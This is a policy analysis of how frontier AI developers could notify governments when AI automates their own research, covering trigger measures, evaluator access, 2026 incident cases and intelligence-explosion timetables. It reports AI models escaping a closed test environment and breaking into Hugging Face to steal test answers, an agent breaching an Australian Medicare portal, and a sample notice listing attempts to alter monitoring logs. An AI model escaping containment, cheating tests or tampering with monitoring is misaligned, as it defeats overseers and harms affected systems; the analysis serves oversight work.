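Anthropic's figures illustrate how much the choice of threshold could affect the timing of a notice. Chan and colleagues cite the company's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the share followed a standard S-shaped adoption curve through those two points, it would have passed 10% in late June and 50% around the end of September, and would reach 90% in early January 2027. On this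 curve, a law with a 10% threshold would require a notice six months earlier than one with a 90% threshold, though two points are far too few for a forecast.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* uses a different definition, under which AI agents automate "most" of a company's research once losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. This definition reflects how much a company depends on its models, but a company is unlikely to test it by experiment, so its managers could only guess whether the threshold had been crossed.

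### What a model can do in tests

A trigger based on tests can produce a notice before anyone has used the model for research. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

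Results vary a lot by type of task. Chan and colleagues point out that in some situations models are already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced researchers can solve given hours or days. Models with high benchmark scores also do not always make staff more productive.

A model could therefore pass one test long before another, and a law would have to specify which one counts. Tests also stop distinguishing good models from better ones once scores approach the maximum. According to Anthropic, success on one benchmark that asks models to reproduce research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

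Longer tasks would help, but they are hard to build. The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that a company should halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. Two months is about 340 working hours, roughly twenty times the horizon that METR could confirm for Mythos Preview. Someone would first have to create tasks of that length and time people doing them.

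### How much research AI does in practice

Companies' records show whether staff hand work to a model. The AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code, for example, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only part of research, and some code is worth little. A post on Redwood Research's blog included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

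Thomas Kwa of METR drew a stronger conclusion from another Anthropic figure. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation.

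OpenAI measures how much work its agents do and how much AI its researchers use. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But a day of agent work may produce nothing useful, and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the evidence was mostly about spending and that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result.

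OpenAI's report also found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure is more informative because it measures how much steering the agents still need, which is closer to what people mean by automation.

Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

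Of these measures, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision seems the best basis for a trigger. But the company decides what counts as a task and as supervision, so it could raise or lower the share by dividing projects differently. Officials would need the company to keep the same method from one report to the next, and to recalculate the old figures if it changed the method.

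### How fast progress is running

A trigger based on pace most closely matches governments' concern about a destabilizing lead. The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.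 The choice of analysis can therefore determine whether a company appears to have doubled its pace or hardly sped up.

The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A rule that looked only at pace could have produced a false alarm then, when AI could do far less research than it can now.

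The company would therefore also have to work out the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other factors for 0.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

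### One company, three dates

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that completes most of the week-long research tasks in its internal tests. The staff need time to learn what they can hand over, and by the end of May AI does half of the company's research with only high-level supervision. In June, progress doubles in speed. The company measures each new model as it appears, and by December it has enough results to be confident of the speedup.

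If the law based the trigger on test results, the notice would arrive in January. It would arrive in June if the trigger were the share of research that AI does, and in December if it were the pace of progress. By December the company would have made a year's progress in six months. The January notice would leave the most time, but officials would have good reason to doubt it, because the model might do badly at real research or the staff might hardly use the model.

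The order could also be different. A company that gave a fairly weak model thousands of small chores might automate a large share of its work before any model passed a hard test. Another might double its pace because its human researchers invented a new training method. A company short of computing power might automate most of its research and never speed up.

No single trigger covers all these cases, so a sensible law would require a notice when a company meets any one trigger and an update when it meets another. This would cause some false alarms, but they would be tolerable if the January notice were only a short alert, with no consequences beyond a follow-up meeting.

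### What researchers want companies to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen indicators. They recommend using several together because each can mislead by itself.

| Source of data | Indicators | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
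| Surveys | Staff estimates of productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output; AI's attempts to subvert research | Defects and subversion are hard to define and detect |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Funding and strategy can also change the figures |

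Some of these would be poor warning signs, including the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because people would do whatever the models could not, so a company could keep hiring until quite late.

They suggest four indicators for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to subvert research, the division of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The last is easy to calculate but hard to interpret on its own. If a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, the share is 80%. Doubling the computing budget raises it to 89%, even if the company uses the new machines only to train a larger model. Officials would also need to know how much of the computing power runs automated researchers.

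The paper mentions industry-wide totals as one way to protect companies' secrets. Totals would show whether the industry as a whole was automating its research, but they would hide one company's lead.

Charnock and colleagues sort what a company should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their most useful questions for this purpose are how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones, how long agents work without steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would include models that customers can also use if the company uses them for sensitive internal work. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting on its best research model by selling limited access to it.

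They would publish only summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality, partly because news of a big shift of computing power toward internal research could push competitors to automate faster.

IFP lists five categories of information: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities relevant to AI research, each company's automation of its own research, its handling of the risks and any incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. IFP opposes legal mandates to publish information in the first three categories, which include most of the figures that would show that a threshold had been crossed. It would rely on companies to publish this information voluntarily, but a company with a growing lead might stop doing so.

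Even with more measurements, someone still has to decide when a company should act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the question of what value of any such indicator would mean that the risk was excessive. Anthropic has published several indicators without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits. The lack of a level is less of a problem for notification than for limits on research, because a government can ask to hear about an indicator's rise from 10% to 50% without deciding that 50% is dangerous.

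### A notice that fits on a page

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, an April 2025 paper that came out of a workshop of 20 experts, made an early proposal for disclosure to companies' home governments. Its authors included researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, so those governments included Beijing as well as Washington. The paper set two thresholds and attached the duty to disclose to the more extreme one. Under the proposal, companies should be ready to disclose by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" meant able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

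At the earlier threshold, where agents automate most research, the paper calls for better oversight inside the company but no report to a government. This makes sense if the only worry is a new weapon, but a government worried about a company's lead would want to be told at that point. The paper also says its thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it would be unfair to fault them for being less precise than a law.

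It does rightly propose that the disclosure include what a company observes in models it uses only internally, which a narrow law could miss. It also suggests that governments could survey or interview technical staff, which would let officials compare the staff's answers with the company's account.

A useful notice could be much shorter than any of these lists. The table uses invented figures to show what the developer in the example might send in June.

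| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | AI completed 50% of research with only high-level supervision in May, up from 10% in January; definition attached and unchanged |
| Model | Internal only; in use since January; completes week-long tasks, against one-day tasks for the best public model |
| Computing power | 35% of research computing runs automated researchers, up from 10% in January |
| Pace | About 1.3 times last year's; plausible range 1.0 to 1.8; method attached |
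| Human review | Experts review 60% of changes to the training process; agents typically work eight hours without steering |
| Incidents | Two attempts to alter monitoring logs, both detected |
| Next six months | A successor in September; computing for automated researchers will double |
| Outside check | An evaluator has seen the underlying data and thinks the pace is nearer 1.6 |

The earlier figures matter as much as the current ones, because a company that rose from 10% to 50% in four months is a much more urgent case than one that has stayed at 50% for a year. Giving the pace as a range keeps officials from mistaking a rough guess for a measurement, and the company's plans for the next six months show officials whether they can wait for the next report.

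The notice leaves out how the company's training methods work, because officials do not need those details to judge whether a lead is growing, and a leak would do less harm without them. Data on staff numbers, spending and the general science of AI belong in a regular report, which analysts have time to study. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues call for data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers, because economists need it to estimate whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade.

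### Who decides that the line is crossed?

Companies currently decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and critics see OpenAI as the clearest case. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* compares the outside testing OpenAI listed for its GPT-5.5 model. Outside organizations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. One was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested whether the model would deliberately underperform. Self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's framework with no outside evaluator.

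The post also argues that OpenAI's speed test is barely measurable, because the company has not defined a generation of improvement or said how many months count as "several". This criticism is fair, and outside evaluators could not fix the problem by themselves, since they would have to apply the same vague words.

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, review its February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

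The next disagreement was narrower. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

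This could happen without dishonesty because, when the evidence is so close to the threshold, whoever makes the decision effectively sets it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and 1.97 is less than two, but the uncertainty was far larger than the gap of 0.03. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further than her colleagues and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

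A better rule would require notice when a company can no longer rule out that it has crossed the threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so under this rule the company would send a notice and explain its doubts. It would sometimes report too early, but this would do little harm because a notice does not stop its research.

Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators internal access. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information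 and ask for delays.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, which an outsider testing only released models could not have done. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely.

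Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable ground for withholding evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government that can keep it confidential. A law could require the company to attach the evaluator's unredacted report to its notice, including any disagreement about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

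Embedded evaluators would also make notices easier to compare, because an evaluator with access to several companies can apply one definition to all of them, which no single company can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information such as how the companies used those models.

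For now, this access depends on agreements the companies negotiated, not on law. IFP proposes that CAISI place its own staff in frontier companies and write guidelines that include risk thresholds for automated research. The government would then set the threshold, the company would report its figures, and someone from outside the company would check them. If Congress gave government staff the right to enter, they could also examine a company that had refused to admit private evaluators.

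## Has a threshold been crossed, and were governments told?

OpenAI has declared that one of its models crossed a threshold for automating AI research. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, it rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the lower of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the next day that the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level.

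There is no public sign that OpenAI notified a government of the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with seven safety points, and none of those listed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) is about telling a government. OpenAI could have reported the rating confidentially, though, and officials could have learned about the model in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how the model behaves. If OpenAI offers the model in the EU, it must also give the AI Office a report that covers the model's use in building other models. California may have received a summary of the risks from internal use. But all of this could have happened without OpenAI telling any of these governments that the model had reached High.

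### What the companies have declared

Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below the High level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model had to track down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI considered too low for a High rating. In other tests, the model wrote fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware and tried to shorten the training of a small language model.

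Each bug counts for about 2.4 percentage points, so a few more fixes could noticeably change the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI brought in outside testers for biology, cybersecurity and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but the card lists none for self-improvement.

Within days of that verdict, OpenAI announced that it had reached its "research intern" goal, as Pogorelec (2026) reported on September 7 in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The two statements are compatible, because the High level requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, and an intern is more junior. But a government that had asked to hear only about the framework's thresholds would have received no notice in September, even though OpenAI had publicly announced a milestone in research automation.

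In November, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at the High level that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. OpenAI had also been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before the launch. A government concerned about a company's lead would want to know when OpenAI first concluded that any of its models had reached High, but the launch date shows only that this happened by November 17.

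OpenAI did not rate either model Critical for self-improvement. It may be harder to tell when a model crosses that threshold, because one test is a fivefold acceleration of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that estimates of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, one of the best-measured trends in the field, still range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the ordinary pace is uncertain by a factor of three, OpenAI could have trouble telling whether progress had become five times as fast.

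In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not crossed its threshold, though METR thought the company's July models might have passed an early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased Anthropic model known as Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. The older model's lead over Mythos 5 suggests that the test is only a rough guide to overall progress. Still, anyone who tested only Anthropic's released models would have missed the highest score.

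Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have kept Model 2 private because it had specialized the model for internal work, considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would help others speed up. A government would need to react quite differently in each case, so a notice about such a model should include the reason for withholding it.

Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an assessment under its framework. The company's *frontier safety* page directs readers to such reports for test results and plans to reduce risks. Google's published finding on whether a model had crossed a threshold would not show whether it had told any government, because its aim of informing governments depends on more than a crossing.

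Because there is so little evidence about notices on research automation, the best guide is how companies handled other serious matters in 2026. All four cases below involved OpenAI, and only one involved Anthropic, so they may reflect OpenAI's habits more than the industry's.

### A cyber threshold announced within a day

OpenAI moved fastest when it suspected that a model had crossed Critical, its highest threshold for cyberattacks. In the first week of August, its tests showed a large improvement in the hacking ability of Astra, a then unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

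On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. It also said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. It did not say whether it had already told any of them, so officials may have learned of the danger at the same time as the public.

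OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and released the model to customers two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Governments therefore had 27 days to act between the August announcement and the release, rather than the two they would have had if OpenAI had waited until it had confirmed the rating.

This is good evidence that a company can report a doubt quickly. The announcement also helped OpenAI in some ways. The company was already under scrutiny for an earlier hack by its models, and the announcement showed that it was taking precautions and advertised how capable its next model was. An announcement about research automation could also impress investors, but competitors would learn from it that they were falling behind.

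### The Hugging Face break-in

The one-day delay is counted from OpenAI's own conclusion, but some outside experts thought its models had already reached the Critical level in July, when two of the models broke out of a closed test environment. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

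OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Four days later, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted three experts who thought the models met, or seemed to meet, the definition of Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. A Critical rating would have obliged OpenAI, under its own framework, to halt further development.

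OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review. Johnson acknowledged that the framework's wording left room for dispute. Its threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind, which give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra thirteen days after Nolan's article and said Astra had not taken part in the break-in.

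OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February. Safety experts said it had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Both disputes were about how to interpret the framework. A deadline that starts when a company reaches a conclusion does not shorten such disputes. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement leave at least as much room for interpretation.

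*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6, one of the two models, only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on July 9. Delaying a release could not give the government time to assess the more capable model in the break-in, because that model was not being released.

Nolan does not give a date on which OpenAI told any government about the break-in. The main official response, California's investigation and lawsuit, came only after the public disclosure.

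### A breach that Australia learned about months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was therefore two to four months. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

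It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the company may have been slow to notice it, slow to report it, or both. If it took weeks to notice, a stricter reporting deadline would have helped little, and better monitoring would have helped more. If it knew early and waited, the delay is more troubling, because the victim was a government service and OpenAI almost certainly knew which country to tell.

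Australia is also not OpenAI's home country. Most proposals for notifying governments about research automation would send the notice to the developer's home government or to a regulator that already has authority over the developer. A country that hosts no frontier developer could still suffer an attack or fall behind economically, but it would depend on the United States to pass on the warning. The Medicare case suggests that even a direct victim abroad can wait a long time to be told.

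### Weaknesses reported to Washington first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government before telling the public, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms.

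The companies' account does not make clear how long they waited before telling the government. But on December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. If the agency was responding to the companies' findings, as seems likely, the government had the information at least three days before the public did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), an article by the news site The Record, reports that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery.

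Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what supporters of notification want. Officials heard privately, could check the claim and could act on it, because standards designed to resist quantum computers already existed and the new findings did not affect them. The companies also had reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and both moved up their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027. Neither could count on keeping the discovery to itself for long, since the other had found weaknesses too.

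### What made notice fast or slow

The table compares the four cases with OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement.

| Matter | When the company knew | When it told a government | First known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Unclear; the breach happened in June | September | Australia was planning stricter rules by November |
| Hugging Face break-in | By July 21 | No date known; public told July 21 | California opened an investigation in September |
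| Possible Critical cyber capability | August 6 | No date known; public told August 7 | OpenAI had paused some internal work by August 7 |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Unclear | Before December 5, probably by December 2 | The National Security Agency urged faster action on December 2 |
| High rating for self-improvement | By November 17 | No notice known; public told November 17 | OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks |

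A problem with an identifiable victim is harder to ignore, because the victim may find evidence in its own computers and can complain, sue or go to the press. Notice can still be slow, as Australia found. Incidents can also change how other companies judge their own models. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior, from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

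Research automation would leave no such victim. A competitor might notice it was losing customers, but could not tell from this whether the leading company had better researchers, more computers or a model that did the research. To find out, officials would depend almost entirely on the company, its employees and any evaluators with internal access.

Companies also need to know whom to tell. For a flaw in encryption or a powerful hacking tool, the United States and Britain have agencies whose staff can understand the report and warn those at risk. There is no equally obvious agency to notify about a model at the High level for self-improvement. CAISI has relevant technical staff, but existing laws don't direct companies to send it such reports. Cal OES accepts reports about incidents and catastrophic risks, but a model that does research well may involve neither. H.R. 9477 would settle this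 question by making the secretary of commerce the recipient.

Speaking to governments about self-improving AI in general is no substitute for telling them whether a threshold has been crossed. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked the United States to lead in setting global standards for self-improving AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the United Nations Security Council a few days later. Such a briefing can prepare diplomats for possible rapid progress, but a company would be unlikely to use it to reveal how advanced its best internal model was, because the council includes rival powers.

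How officials respond also matters, because a company has more reason to warn them early if they can help. In the cryptography case, officials could tell network operators to switch to standards that already existed. In mid-2026, the US government responded to models' hacking ability by restricting access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could become more willing to consult officials before a release as a result, but they could also conclude that an early warning leads to lost sales.

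Research automation has no equivalent of a software patch or a new encryption standard, and limiting sales would leave OpenAI's own researchers free to use the model. OpenAI first responded to its High rating by strengthening its own monitoring and testing. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the rating but doubted these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

The biggest difference from the cryptography case may be that a company that has automated its research benefits from silence, because each month of secrecy can add to its lead over rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were exposed to the weaknesses they had found, so they gained from warning others. A company with automated research might still tell a government that could keep the secret, but it would have less to gain than they did and might fear a leak or new restrictions.

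A notice about research automation should in one respect be easier to send than a notice about a break-in. After a break-in, a company has to work out what its model did, which systems it reached and whether an attacker could exploit the same flaw, which can take weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic already measure how much research their models do. They could send those figures to officials as soon as they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did publicly for GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in August. For Astra, this might have given a government some warning before launch day.

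## How much time would a notice give?

Waiting 15 days for a company's report matters little if AI progress continues at today's pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the company could make what is now about five months of progress in that time. Nobody knows whether automated research will ever move that fast, but economists have worked out the conditions this would require, and their calculations give a rough idea of how long a government would have to respond.

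### Returns to research effort

The main unknown is what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define it by what happens when a field doubles its research effort. If its software then needs half the computing power to get the same results, *r* is 1. If it needs a quarter, *r* is 2.

Once AI does all the research, r determines whether the feedback loop speeds up. More efficient software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same machines, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easiest ideas first. When r is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress stays steady. If r is below 1, the work required grows faster than the workforce and progress fades, while if r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last.

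Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the 90% interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1. The widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill also distrust their data, because counting the papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields. When they used OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget instead, they got an r of about 0.96.

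### From full automation to a tenfold pace

In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable. In their model, the growth rate of software quality A is a constant times A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

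Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. The second would then take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

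The same formula gives the dates at which progress would pass lower speeds.

| Pace of progress | Months after full automation | Months left before a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 | 17 |
| Twice today's | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Five times today's | 15 | 2 |
| Ten times today's | 17 | 0 |

More than half of the time passes before the pace doubles. A government that waited until the pace had risen fivefold before paying attention would have about two months until the pace doubled again.

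The timetable assumes that progress will still run at today's pace when AI research becomes fully automated. It probably overstates the time available, because partial automation should already have sped up progress by then. If the pace had doubled, progress would be ten times as fast as today about seven and a half months after full automation, instead of seventeen.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that progress becomes infinitely fast after about 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why this will not happen. A company needs time to design a better model, train it and put it to work, a cycle whose length Ord calls the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, only a finite number of improvements can fit into any period. Progress could still accelerate very sharply, and a tenfold pace remains possible. The generation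 time is also a useful measure for reporting. A quarterly report would cover one generation if each takes three months, but thirteen if each takes a week.

### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues' timetable leaves out several obstacles, of which limited computing power is probably the most important. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if a company's computing power stays fixed, their estimates of r should fall by two-thirds, which puts all of them below 1. With the same λ and β as before, the first doubling would still take 4.5 months, but the second would take about 6.6 months and the third about 9.6. In practice computing power is not fixed, and Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's spending on it has grown about 3.7-fold a year.

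How much a compute shortage would slow AI research depends on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from the study that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

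Even if computing power limits how fast software can progress, that limit might be high. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which researchers can only partly replace computing power. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A company short of computing power could therefore still pass a tenfold pace.

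Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Companies now rely more on models that generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, as it often can in AI research, and less well in fields such as biology, where answers come from slow, expensive experiments.

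Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that companies can offset this drag if they automate new tasks fast enough. But it adds that growth may take many decades to take off if it is only just strong enough to accelerate. The timetable is similarly sensitive to r. If r were 1.05 instead of 1.39, with β unchanged, reaching a tenfold pace would take about ten years.

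The last obstacle is the length of training runs. A run of three months or more delays the next generation of models, but it also gives the company months of warning that a stronger model is coming. That warning is shorter if the company can keep improving a finished model with further training, or can train the next one more efficiently.

In July, two economists writing for METR (2026) reviewed most of these obstacles. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to Lorica, METR's later study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

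Computing power seems the strongest reason to doubt the 17-month timetable. But r mainly describes the long run, as Ho and Whitfill point out. A lead can grow in a short burst, so a government could face a destabilizing one without any intelligence explosion. If a company's research ran five times as fast for six months and then fell back to today's pace, the company would still have gained two years on a rival that never sped up.

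### What a reporting delay costs

The next table converts the reporting periods in current laws and bills into months of progress at today's pace. Each figure is the reporting period multiplied by the speed-up, assuming that a company reports on the last permitted day and that its pace stays constant until then.

| Delay | Twice today's pace | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.2 months | 0.5 months | 1 month |
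| 7 days | 0.5 months | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 15 days | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4.9 months |
| One quarter | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |

At twice today's pace, the choice between 72 hours and 15 days hardly matters, because the difference is less than a month of progress. At ten times today's pace, the difference is about four months. A quarterly report is much slower. A company could cross a threshold at any point in the quarter, so the average wait would be about a month and a half, which is still 15 months of progress at a tenfold pace.

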